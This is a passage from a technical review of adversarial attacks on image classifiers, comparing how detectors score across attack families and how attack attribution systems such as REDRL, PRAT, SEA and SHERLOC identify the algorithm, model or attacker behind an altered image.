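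The gap between A and B is less certain. The strongest evidence for it would be five photographs that the detector missed only in B and none that it missed only in A. Even then, a split this uneven would occur one time in 16 if the two families were equally hard.

These errors account only for the choice of photographs. Other algorithms from family C might give quite different results, which is a reason to test several and report their scores separately. The table also leaves out false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) notes that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never flags a clean image, or useless if it flags many.

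"Worst case" sometimes means the lowest family score, which is 60% here and can't be lower than the share for which all three are caught. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) uses the term this way for ten models and several norms. The models' average score across norms was 12.3 points below their L-infinity score, and their lowest score was 23.5 points below it. The lowest score was therefore 11.2 points below the average, although the abstract gives this gap as 23.5.

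The choice of summary can also change which method ranks higher. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to reduce its average loss over four attacks and another to reduce the largest of the four losses. The first had higher average accuracy (41.2% against 40.0%), but the second labelled more images correctly under all four attacks (21.4% against 14.7%).

The number of attacks in a family also affects its scores. If a detector catches each attack 90% of the time, independently, its worst-case score is 90% for a family with one attack and 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% for a family with five. Pooling all the attacks can also shift averages, because families with more attacks get more weight. Using the same number of attacks and restarts per family solves both problems. If that isn't possible, researchers can average within each family first, and compute worst-case scores from the same number of randomly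 selected attacks per family.

### Leaving out a whole family

A detector's score on a family it was trained on doesn't show how it would handle a new one. Ben Hmida and colleagues make this point about their own detector, which did almost perfectly after training on all six image attacks in the test. They describe this result as robustness to several known attacks and test transfer separately.

To test a detector on an unseen family, researchers have to keep that family out of the validation data as well as the training data, because they often use validation data to set the detector's threshold and choose its final version. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) follows this rule for a detector of attacks on language models.

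To test whether the family matters, leaving one algorithm out of training isn't enough if closely related ones stay in. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) trained several detectors only on FGSM-type examples. One detector, NS, worked on two iterative variants of FGSM but failed on the other attacks tested. Testing it on only those two variants would have made it look as if it worked on attacks in general.

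*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD and treats AutoAttack as an unseen family. In most settings, the detector transferred best to AutoAttack, which is unsurprising because AutoAttack includes two variants of PGD.

The grouping also limits what a held-out test can show. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, then did the reverse, and accuracy was at least 96.67%. But all six image attacks used L-infinity budgets of up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. The result is evidence that the detector transfers between white-box and black-box attacks when perturbations are large, but it doesn't show whether the detector would transfer to another norm.

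Interpreting a low score on a held-out family requires a second detector that was trained with that family. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first detector catches 60% of the family. If the second catches 95%, the first failed to generalise. If the second catches only 62%, the family is simply hard to detect. Both detectors should have the same amount of training data, or the extra examples may explain the difference.

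### What a difference between families means

Different scores for different families don't by themselves show that a detector trained on one family fails on another, or that the best method depends on the family. In the invented example with 95, 90 and 60 images caught, the detector may have been trained on all three families. An operator can expect more misses from family C, but can't tell from this result whether more training data would help.

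It doesn't tell the operator whether to choose another detector either. A second detector that catches 85 images from A, 80 from B and 50 from C also does worst on C, but the first detector is better on every family. A third detector that catches 80 from each family is worse than the first on A and B but better on C, so which of the two is better depends on the family.

Kang and colleagues found such a change with real networks. Their held-out attacks were an L1 attack, warping, changes to JPEG data, fog, snow and a kind of patterned noise. The table gives scores on their scale, where 100 means as good as training against the attack itself:

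| Network trained against | L-infinity score | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, size 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Someone who tested only L-infinity attacks would choose the first network, while someone worried about the other six would probably choose the second.

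## Naming the attack from the example

If the online marketplace discovers that a seller altered a photograph of a knife to get it listed, an attack identification system might name the algorithm used, or at least its family. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, hope this will help trace attacks to the people responsible, as investigators already do with malware. The algorithm's name can't identify a person, because anyone can download the code for an attack such as PGD. But it does give some information about the seller's resources, since PGD needs a model whose gradients the seller can compute.

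DARPA, the US military's research agency, calls this field "reverse engineering of deceptions". Yao, Guo and colleagues use the name more broadly, to include finding the manipulated parts of a photograph.

### Recovering the perturbation

The evidence is in the perturbation, which is much fainter than the photograph it sits on. Most systems therefore work in three steps:

1. Estimate the clean image x̂ from the altered image x′.
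2. Subtract the estimate, which leaves the residue r = x′ − x̂.
3. Give the residue, often together with x′, to a classifier trained on residues from known attacks.

Because x′ = x + δ, the residue is

r = δ + (x − x̂),

or the true perturbation plus the error in the estimate. Take the four-pixel image 0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.40, which an L-infinity attack changes to 0.40, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50. If the system estimates the clean image as 0.48, 0.42, 0.58, 0.43, the residue is −0.08, +0.08, −0.08, +0.07. All four changes are about the same size, which is typical of an L-infinity attack. An L2 attack on the same model would have made changes of −0.09, +0.045, −0.045 and +0.09. Errors of 0.05 in the estimate would be enough to confuse the two.

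The estimate can be simple. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) compressed the altered image as a JPEG and subtracted the result from the altered image, since compression tends to remove small perturbations. The 17 classes were FGSM, L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and Square Attack, each at four budgets, and a universal patch. They used only successful attacks and kept training and test photographs separate.

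| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Altered image | 54.8% |
| Residue from compressed sensing | 55.4% |
| Residue from JPEG | 85.1% |
| True perturbation | 99.4% |

Compressed sensing rebuilds an image from a random subset of its pixels. Using this method worked no better than using the altered image directly, so a poor estimate can cancel the benefit of subtracting. The figure for the altered image is an average of four training runs with a standard deviation of almost 16 points, so the model learned far more in some runs than in others.

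Souri and colleagues trained a network to make the estimate. Their system, REDRL, trains this network towards four goals at once. The estimate should match the clean image pixel by pixel, it should produce similar activations in a separate network, and an ordinary image classifier should give it the same label. The fourth goal is that the residue should help the attack classifier name the attack. They tested REDRL on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs in 200 classes:

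| Source of the image | CIFAR-10, image alone | CIFAR-10, with residue | Tiny ImageNet, image alone | Tiny ImageNet, with residue | Tiny ImageNet, with true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.0% | 100% | 62.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| PGD | 73.5% | 99.9% | 88.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 97.4% | 53.2% | 75.3% | 64.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 73.4% | 96.6% | 28.0% | 66.3% | 96.4% |
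| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 33.4% | 74.1% | 24.2% | 57.7% | 92.7% |
| Patch | 58.4% | 99.9% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| All | 57.5% | 94.2% | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |

The residue helps a lot on both datasets. Souri and colleagues attribute the lower result on Tiny ImageNet to the dataset's variety, which makes clean images harder to estimate.

For DeepFool on Tiny ImageNet, REDRL's residue gave better results than the true perturbation. This is possible because the fourth goal rewards the network for leaving anything in the residue that helps identify the attack, whether or not the attack put it there.

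Accuracy on individual attacks also depends on how the system divides its errors among them. When Souri and colleagues removed the training goal about the image's label, accuracy on DeepFool rose from 75.3% to 93.8%, while accuracy on the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner fell from 57.7% to 43.0%. Overall accuracy changed by only about three points. The system seems to have trouble separating DeepFool from the two Carlini-Wagner attacks, and small changes in training affect which of the three names it assigns.

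REDRL's score on patches was near-perfect, but most of the patched CIFAR-10 images weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the attacked networks still labelled 76% to 80% of them correctly. REDRL had learned to recognise a small altered square, whether or not the square caused a misclassification.

### Naming the attack or naming its family

In PRAT, the largest of these tests, Ambati and colleagues used over 180,000 altered ImageNet photographs from 13 attacks on three networks. Their system also estimates the clean image and subtracts it from the altered one, using a network that combines local detail with patterns across the whole picture. They trained one version to name the attack and another to name its family (gradient-based, decision-based or universal).

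| Method | Attack (13 answers) | Family (3 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 7.7% | 46% |
| Standard network, image alone | 73.20% | 84.21% |
| Full system, with residue | 80.14% | 84.72% |

Families seem only slightly easier to identify than attacks. The full system named the attack correctly 80.14% of the time, and because every correct attack name also gives the right family, it must have had the family right at least that often. A separate system trained to identify families scored only 4.6 points above that minimum.

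The most common errors in naming the attack were among DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool, another gradient-based attack that makes very small changes. Confusing these three doesn't matter for identifying the family, since all of them are gradient-based. Translating the 13 attack names into families might therefore work as well as the separate system for identifying families, or better.

The 46% for guessing also depends on how the attacks are grouped. The paper's summary table counts nine attacks as gradient-based instead of six. Under that grouping, someone who always answered "gradient-based" would be right 69% of the time, which makes 84.72% much less impressive.

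The residue improved the naming of attacks by seven points but the naming of families by only half a point, so most of what separates these three families is evidently visible in the altered image itself. Within the decision-based family, the system recognised the noise, blur and contrast attacks almost perfectly, but did worse on the Boundary Attack.

A family label would be most useful for an attack that the system has never seen. Ambati and colleagues tested this by leaving some attacks out of training and having the system predict their families, and accuracy fell to 57.2%. Guessing among three equally common families would give 33%, but if one family is larger, always naming it can do much better. The system may therefore have learned to recognise 13 particular attacks but little of what attacks in the same family have in common.

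### What the traces come from

A classifier that correctly labels an attack as PGD may be relying on the norm, the size of the perturbation, the number of steps or a quirk of one software library. Dotter and colleagues tried to separate some of these possibilities. They attacked three networks with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, then trained a new classifier for each question, using only the altered images.

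| What the classifier had to name | Guessing | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, all three with L2 | 33% | 70–78% | 66–78% |
| Network the attack was computed on | 33% | 50–83% | 84–100% |
| Norm used by FGSM | 50% | 70–90% | 99–100% |
| Norm used by DeepFool | 50% | 60% | 99% |
| How far L2 DeepFool overshoots | 33% | 32–33% | 49% |
| FGSM's L-infinity budget | 33% | 67–70% | 32% |

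The first row is good evidence that algorithms leave their own traces, because all three use the same norm. The norm also leaves a trace when the algorithm stays the same, though that trace is weak for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. DeepFool's overshoot, which sets how far the finished image goes past the class boundary, left no trace that the classifier could use on CIFAR-10.

In the last MNIST result, all three networks scored 32%, about what a classifier gets if it always gives the same answer. This is odd because the budgets were 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2, and on a black background the smallest is easy to tell from the largest by eye. The training probably failed, so the result is weak evidence on whether the budget can be identified from the example.

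Perturbation size could explain part of the success in identifying the attack algorithm. Dotter and colleagues tried to compare only perturbations of similar size, but this left too few examples of some attacks to draw a conclusion. Nicholson and Emanuele plotted two measures of image quality for their attacks and saw no obvious clusters. They accept that this doesn't rule out image quality as an explanation.

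Larger perturbations are easier to identify. In PRAT, accuracy on FGSM rose from 74.9% with a budget of 2 to 94.5% with a budget of 16, on the 0-to-255 scale. Nicholson and Emanuele also found that small budgets caused the most errors. When they added four more L2 budgets between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy from JPEG residues fell from 85.1% to 72.1%, while accuracy from the true perturbations stayed at 97.2%. The perturbations still contained the attack's trace, but subtracting a JPEG no longer recovered that trace well enough.

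Nicholson and Emanuele ask whether identification depends on the family, using three families: norm-limited white-box attacks, norm-limited black-box attacks, and patches. But the black-box family contains only Square Attack and the patch family only one patch attack, so a result for either could reflect the family or just that one attack. Within the white-box family, L-infinity attacks were easier to identify than L2 attacks.

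Even that difference may come from the budgets, as the L2 attacks may have been harder to identify because they changed the images less. If the photographs had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, each had 150,528 values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest L-infinity budget in the study, gives a change with an L2 length of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5. Three of the four L2 budgets were smaller than that.

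Two attacks with the same norm and budget give a clearer comparison. In the REDRL study, PGD and the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner both used budgets of 4, 8 and 16. On Tiny ImageNet, the system identified PGD almost perfectly but Carlini-Wagner only 57.7% of the time. Souri and colleagues also measured which parts of the attacked network contributed unusually strongly to its errors. These were mostly the final layers for PGD, but almost all layers for Carlini-Wagner. Both results suggest that the algorithm matters separately from the norm.

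How the system processes the image can determine which trace of the attack it finds. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) tested FGSM and PGD on two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, with different step sizes and numbers of steps. These combinations and the clean images made up 13 classes. One classifier received the image itself, and another received only counts of how often each pair of neighbouring pixel values occurred.

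The classifier that used pixel pairs was better at separating clean images, FGSM and PGD, scoring 0.978 against 0.919, where 1 is perfect. But it was worse at identifying which network the attacker had used, scoring 0.865 against 0.925. It attributed 74.6% of the weakest FGSM images made on VGG16 to FGSM with the same step size on ResNet50.

Goebel and colleagues also tried to estimate settings between those in the training data. Their estimates of the step size were useful. For PGD's number of steps, which was 8, 12 or 16, the root-mean-square error ranged from 3.42 to 4.17 across their methods. If the three values were equally common, always answering 12 would have given an error of √((4² + 0² + 4²)/3) ≈ 3.27, lower than any of their methods achieved.

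The attack software is the hardest factor to rule out. Dotter and colleagues took all three of their attacks from the CleverHans library and leave comparing libraries to future work. *AttackBench* showed that different implementations of the same attack can perform very differently, so their images may differ too. A fair test would be to train a classifier on one library's PGD images and test it on another's.

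### Which model the attacker used

A seller who can't see inside the marketplace's model may use another model to alter the photograph. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to infer that second model's features from the altered image. They built 135 image networks from five architectures, varying the filter size, the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) and the share of weights set to zero.

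They trained one network to predict several features of the model at once. This is called multi-task learning, which Guo, Han and colleagues also applied to attack attribution in 2023. The results below are for 27 versions of one architecture on CIFAR-10. Each feature had three possible values, so guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Attack | Image alone | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
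|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| PGD, L2 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Attacks that use the model's exact gradients reveal the most about the model. NES reveals less because it only estimates gradients from the model's scores. Square Attack uses random search, so even knowing its exact perturbation reveals little about the model. The attacker's access matters here because it determines how much information about the model goes into the perturbation.

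Traces of the attack algorithm differ from traces of the model it was used on. In Nicholson and Emanuele's study, a classifier given the true perturbation could identify Square Attack almost without error, but the same kind of evidence barely reveals which model was attacked.

The norm matters in this task as well. Yao and colleagues found that systems trained on one attack worked best on related attacks, which fell into three groups: L-infinity attacks that use gradients, L2 attacks that use gradients, and attacks that estimate gradients from queries. Training on a mixture of four attacks from these groups improved results on all the other attacks except Square Attack. This transfer between related attacks is better evidence for families than a high score on attacks the system was trained on.

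The researchers also tried to identify features of the model on which an attacker had prepared a transfer attack. These features were hard to identify when attacks transferred easily between the models being compared. Attacks transferred well between networks that differed only in their share of zero weights, and the system often confused those networks. Attacks on networks with the common ReLU activation function transferred poorly to networks with smoother functions, and the system rarely confused the two kinds.

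### Records of queries

An attacker who queries the marketplace's model sends it an image with each attempt, and the marketplace can store these images along with the finished photograph. *SEA* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2023) uses such records to identify black-box attacks after they have happened.

SEA starts from the finished adversarial example and searches the logs for similar images. It then subtracts each query from the next to show what the attacker changed at every step. HopSkipJump, for example, sends a batch of noisy images to estimate a gradient and then tries points along a line to find the class boundary. SEA sorts steps into twelve types, including several kinds of noise, line searches and exact repeats. The attack's fingerprint is a table of the probabilities that one type of step follows another.

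This table is a hidden Markov model, a standard way to describe a process whose stages an observer can't see. For each known attack, SEA calculates how probable the recorded queries would be if that attack had produced them, then picks the attack that makes them most probable. An analyst can also see which type of step SEA assigned to each query.

Gao and colleagues tested eleven variants of eight attacks. With only one earlier incident of each variant to learn from, SEA correctly identified the variant in 91% to 93% of new incidents on ImageNet and 80% to 83% on CIFAR-10. With more recorded incidents, accuracy rose above 95% on ImageNet and above 90% on CIFAR-10. Classifiers of finished images, by contrast, typically need thousands of examples per attack.

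Query records also provide the clearest evidence that an attack's code leaves traces. The ART library's versions of Square Attack and the decision-based attack SignOPT sent over half of their queries twice. Gao and colleagues traced the repeats to three bugs. After they fixed these, the queries looked like those from another library. Repeated queries don't change the finished image, so a system that sees only that image could not detect them.

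This also means that SEA may sometimes recognise a program rather than an attack. Gao and colleagues accept this, defining an attack by its observed behaviour and pointing out that infinitely many programs could produce the same sequence of queries. Settings seem to matter less than behaviour. SEA still recognised the NES attack every time when they increased its step size up to a thousandfold.

Attackers can try to disguise their queries. In one test, the attacker mixed noisy dummy queries into a HopSkipJump attack, and SEA's accuracy on it fell from 93% to between 56% and 59%. After one such incident was added to SEA's records, it recognised the disguised attack every time. Attackers can't change queries that are already in the log, which helps the investigator.

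SEA does worse with attacks that aren't in its records. When Gao and colleagues removed one attack at a time, its first answer was "unknown" in only 46% of cases, mainly because it confused the missing attack with a close relative. It also can't help with an image prepared entirely on another model, because the marketplace would have no earlier queries to examine. It requires the marketplace to store its users' images, although copies reduced to 32 × 32 pixels still gave about 90% accuracy on ImageNet once enough incidents were available.

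### Different attackers, same perturbation

Knowing the perturbation exactly may still not be enough to learn what the attacker knew or wanted. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, prove this for linear models. They describe an attacker by three things:

- **Knowledge:** the model that the attacker believes they are attacking.
- **Capability:** the set of changes that the attacker can make.
- **Objective:** how much the attacker values different changes in the model's output.

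They prove that for any perturbation and any choice of two of these, some choice of the third makes that perturbation the attacker's best one. So an investigator who sees only the perturbation can't determine all three.

A model with two inputs shows how this happens. Suppose an investigator sees that someone changed the inputs by (0.6, 0.8).

Attacker A knows the model's weights are (3, 4) and can make any change with an L2 length of at most 1. To raise the score as much as possible, A should move in the direction of the weights. Scaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

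Attacker B wrongly believes that the weights are (1, 1), but finds the second input easier to change than the first. B's problem is to

maximise δ₁ + δ₂ subject to δ₁²/0.84 + δ₂²/1.12 ≤ 1.

The limit is an ellipse. At the best point on it, each change is proportional to its weight times the denominator under its square, so δ₁ : δ₂ = 0.84 : 1.12 = 3 : 4. The only point on the ellipse with positive changes in that ratio is again (0.6, 0.8), because 0.36/0.84 + 0.64/1.12 = 1. Under B, the expected rise in the score is 1.4.

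A understands the model perfectly and B doesn't, yet they make the same change. More observations wouldn't tell them apart, because a linear model has the same weights for every input and both attackers would make this change every time. Outside information would help. If the investigator knew that the limit was a circle of radius 1, they could rule out B, since an attacker who believed the weights were (1, 1) would then choose about (0.71, 0.71).

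The theorem is less general than its wording suggests. The proof of the part about objectives requires a square, invertible weight matrix, so the model must have as many outputs as inputs. A linear CIFAR-10 classifier, with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, doesn't meet this condition. In the example with one output, no objective could make an attacker who believed the weights were (1, 1) and was bound by the circular limit choose (0.6, 0.8). But the ambiguity between knowledge and capability remains, and it is enough to make A and B indistinguishable.

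The theorem also doesn't contradict the studies that identify attack algorithms, because it concerns attackers who always find the best perturbation. Attack algorithms usually don't find it on deep networks, and the particular ways they fall short may make them recognisable. An investigator could therefore correctly identify PGD and still not know how much the attacker understood about the target.

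Choi and colleagues built a program, also called SHERLOC, that searches for an attacker whose best perturbations match the observed ones. It needs the clean inputs, the altered inputs, and the general form of the attacker's problem. They separately scored how well the attacker it found reproduced the attacks and how close it was to the real attacker. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess.

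On linear models with artificial data, SHERLOC scored at least 0.95 for reproducing the attacks. Its score for recovering the attacker's capability fell from 1.00 with two inputs to 0.17 with eight and 0.07 with sixteen, even though it was given the shape of the limit and only had to find its orientation. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, the capability score was −11.7, far worse than the starting guess, although SHERLOC reproduced the attacks perfectly.

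Results were better on polynomial models, where the best change differs from one input to another and each new attack adds information. On artificial data, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capability and objective almost perfectly. It recovered the attacker's knowledge much less well, scoring about 0.5 for twelve inputs, and increasing the observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely helped. Capability scores were much lower on real data, between 0.19 and 0.49 on pen-drawn digits and −4.4 on the breast cancer data.

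An inferred attacker can still be useful for defence, because the defender needs to predict the attacks and doesn't need to know the reasons for them. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker and measured

gain = (result with inferred attacker − result with starting guess) / (result with real attacker − result with starting guess).

A gain of 1 means the inferred attacker was as useful as the real one. When SHERLOC inferred the attacker's knowledge, the gain was between 0.89 and 1.00. For a linear model of the pen-drawn digits, it was at least 0.95, even though SHERLOC recovered almost nothing about what the attacker really knew. When SHERLOC inferred the objective, the gain was between 0.72 and 1.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for a version given the same background information but no attacks.

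These are shares of small improvements. On the digits, training against the real attacker raised the linear model's average probability for the correct class by 0.065 compared with the starting guess, and the other classification tests had even less room for improvement. For capability, the possible improvement was generally below 0.02, too little to tell whether the inferred attacker helped.

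## Detecting altered inputs across families

An attack identification system also works as a detector if "clean" is one of its possible outputs, but it covers only the attacks on its list. The online marketplace would rather flag every altered photograph, including those made with attacks its engineers have never seen. Whether a detector can do this depends on what it measures and on which images its designers used to build it.

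### How detectors work

To build a supervised detector, the designer alters photographs with known attacks, measures some property of the clean and altered versions, and trains a small classifier on the measurements. Granese and colleagues tested three such detectors in their study MEAD. NSS measures statistical regularities that natural photographs share and that perturbations disturb. LID uses the outputs of the network's hidden layers to estimate how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input. KD-BU estimates how densely clean images cluster around the input in the last hidden layer, and how uncertain the model's answer is.

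Other detectors need only clean images. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for instance by reducing the number of colour levels, which tends to destroy a small perturbation. If the model's prediction changes a lot, the original image is suspicious. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on clean images, it tends to rebuild altered ones badly, so MagNet treats a large error as a sign that the image may have been altered. It can also compare the model's predictions before and after rebuilding.

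Zero-shot detectors borrow a large model that someone built for another purpose. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, use CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a text that match. Their detector compares a photograph with ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten similarities into one score:

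s = Σⱼ vⱼ · (uⱼ − mⱼ) / σⱼ.

Here uⱼ is the photograph's similarity to phrase j, and mⱼ and σⱼ are the average and standard deviation of that similarity over 200 clean photographs. The weights vⱼ define the combination that varies most among those clean photographs. Small changes in the wording of a phrase can greatly affect detection. "An image with noise" separates clean from altered images well for most attacks, but "A noisy image" hardly separates them.

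### Five detectors and four groups of attacks

MEAD is the clearest older test of whether detection depends on the family. Granese and colleagues trained the three supervised detectors on a single attack, L-infinity PGD with a budget of about 8/255. They tested those detectors, along with feature squeezing and MagNet, on attacks grouped by norm and on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 8 pixels. The table gives the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, and the norm-limited attacks in it maximise the usual loss.

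| Detector | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 88.5% |
| LID | 69.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| KD-BU | 70.0% | 71.6% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8% | 87.4% | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| MagNet | 49.8% | 52.3% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Which family is hardest to detect depends on the detector. Feature squeezing does best on L1 attacks, where MagNet does no better than chance, but MagNet outperforms feature squeezing on L-infinity attacks.

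Training on an L-infinity attack only partly explains the pattern. NSS and LID did better on L-infinity than on the other two norms, but KD-BU was trained on the same attack and did worst on L-infinity. NSS and LID did even better on rotated and shifted images, which they weren't trained on. These changes are large, since a shift of 8 pixels is a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

The perturbation budgets also differ a lot between the groups. The L-infinity budgets range from the usual 8/255 to about sixteen times that, and the L1 budgets from less than half the usual 12 to a little over three times it. Granese and colleagues found that larger perturbations are generally easier to detect, which may explain much of MagNet's advantage on L-infinity attacks. Feature squeezing did worse on that group despite the large budgets, perhaps because a large perturbation remains after the input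 is simplified, so the model's prediction is wrong in the same way before and after.

Changing what an attack maximises can matter as much as changing the norm. One of the alternatives to the usual loss in MEAD is the Gini impurity score,

1 − √(Σ q²),

where the sum runs over the model's probabilities q for all classes. The score is high when the model is unsure, so maximising it tends to leave an image near a class boundary, whereas the usual loss pushes it deep into a wrong class. When L1 attacks maximised this score, feature squeezing's AUROC fell from 92.8% to 73.5%, almost exactly its result for L-infinity attacks with the usual loss. LID's AUROC on the same L1 attacks rose from 69.6% to 88.9%. Two sets of images from the same algorithm and norm can therefore look as different to a detector as images from two norms.

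The ranking of families also changes with the dataset. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, NSS scored 97.0% on L1 attacks and 89.5% on L-infinity attacks, whereas on photographs it scored higher on L-infinity attacks. MagNet's score on L1 attacks rose from chance on photographs to 98.2% on MNIST.

### Catching every attack

Granese and colleagues mainly use a stricter, worst-case score, which requires the detector to catch every successful attack at a given norm and budget. Under this score, feature squeezing's AUROC on L1 attacks fell from 92.8% to 75.4%, and its false-positive rate at 95% detection rose from 25.1% to 64.8%. NSS was the best detector on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 71.8% across the norms, and KD-BU was close to chance at 53.0%.

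Granese and colleagues conclude that L-infinity attacks are the hardest to detect, and point out that their L-infinity group has more attacks per budget. Each L1 budget has only PGD, in four versions that maximise different functions. Each L-infinity budget also has FGSM and PGD without the random start, for a total of about twelve versions, plus the Carlini-Wagner and Square attacks at some budgets. If a detector caught each version 95% of the time, independently, it would catch all four 81% of the time but all twelve only 54% of the time.

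The averages on CIFAR-10 support their conclusion for only two of the five detectors. Under the strict score, KD-BU and feature squeezing had their highest false-positive rates on L-infinity attacks, while NSS and MagNet had their lowest. MagNet's rate was 46.1% on L-infinity attacks and 93.7% on L1 attacks. The extra attacks make the L-infinity group harder, but not the hardest for every detector.

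The strict score can be higher than the score for one of the attacks it includes. Feature squeezing's strict score on L1 is 75.4%, compared with 73.5% for the Gini version alone. This happens because the study discards failed attacks, so the two scores cover different photographs. If the Gini attack fails on a photograph but another attack succeeds, the photograph counts only towards the strict score.

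### Transfer to attacks outside the training data

MEAD included detectors trained on one attack but no counterparts trained on the others, so a low score could mean poor transfer or an attack that is hard to detect. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds of detector. Its method compares an image with 70 phrases about ordinary things such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities, and how they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, in 43 numbers and feeds these to a small neural network.

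The researchers trained a separate detector on each attack, then tested the one trained on L-infinity PGD against the other attacks. The figures below are averages of the reported AUROCs over three datasets and three CLIP-type models.

| Test attack | What differs from PGD | Trained on the test attack | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Algorithm | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| MI-FGSM (many-step FGSM with momentum) | Algorithm | 97.8% | 95.0% |
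| Carlini-Wagner | Algorithm and norm (L2) | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Flow (warping) | Algorithm and type of change | 99.6% | 92.8% |

The detector lost about two or three points when only the algorithm changed, and about four or seven when the constraint changed as well. Warping was the easiest of the four attacks to detect when the detector had trained on it and the hardest when it had not. Without that training, the probability that the detector rates a clean image as more suspicious than a warped one rose from 0.4% to 7.2%. This is fairly good evidence that the family matters for transfer, but the loss is modest and there were only two attacks on each side.

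The same study tested a much simpler detector that uses only CLIP's confidence in its top answer, and the hardest attack to detect again depended on the dataset. Carlini-Wagner images were the hardest to detect on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 66% to 73%, but the easiest on Tiny ImageNet, with AUROCs of at least 98.8%.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 51 measurements of the image itself, mostly its frequencies and how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The researchers trained three small classifiers on these measurements: a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They trained on one attack and tested on others, including DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet pictures. The last column gives AUROC, and the other results are accuracies.

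| Trained on | Tested on | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost | XGBoost, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| PGD | Carlini-Wagner | 98.0% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 88.8% | 86.2% | 89.8% | 99.3% |

Going from PGD to Carlini-Wagner probably changes the norm as well as the algorithm, since Yang and colleagues used different norms for their attacks and Carlini-Wagner usually uses L2. Going from FGSM to PGD usually changes only the algorithm. Judged by accuracy, some transfers seem to fail, but XGBoost's AUROC stays above 99% throughout. It still ranks almost all the altered images above the clean ones, and most of its errors come from a threshold that is wrong for the new attack. An operator would have trouble choosing a better one without examples of the new attack,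 or at least a good idea of how the detector would score them.

Detectors based on image frequencies are especially vulnerable to differences in file format, because JPEG compression changes the frequencies they measure. Such a difference alone could produce near-perfect transfer.

NeuroTrace, a detector by Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, records which parts of a network respond to an input and how they are connected. A second network then classifies the resulting graph. The transfer tests on images all used L-infinity attacks and varied only the algorithm and the attacker's access. After training on white-box attacks, the detector's accuracy was 98.33% on each of the three black-box attacks. After training on black-box attacks, it was 100% on FGSM and on AutoAttack's version of PGD, and 96.67% on ordinary PGD.

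Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 30 altered and 30 clean images per attack, which makes them rather imprecise. A detector that catches 90% of altered images would catch all 30 in about one test in 24. The method is also slow, taking an average of 16 to 21 seconds to build the graph for one CIFAR-10 image.

### Detectors without a training attack

A zero-shot detector's results can depend on the attack family, even though it has no training attack to overfit. Krakover and colleagues tested their detector on altered images made for four classifiers. Its AUROC was 83.2% to 99.8% on five L-infinity attacks but 62.8% to 86.3% on two L2 attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which were the hardest to detect for every classifier.

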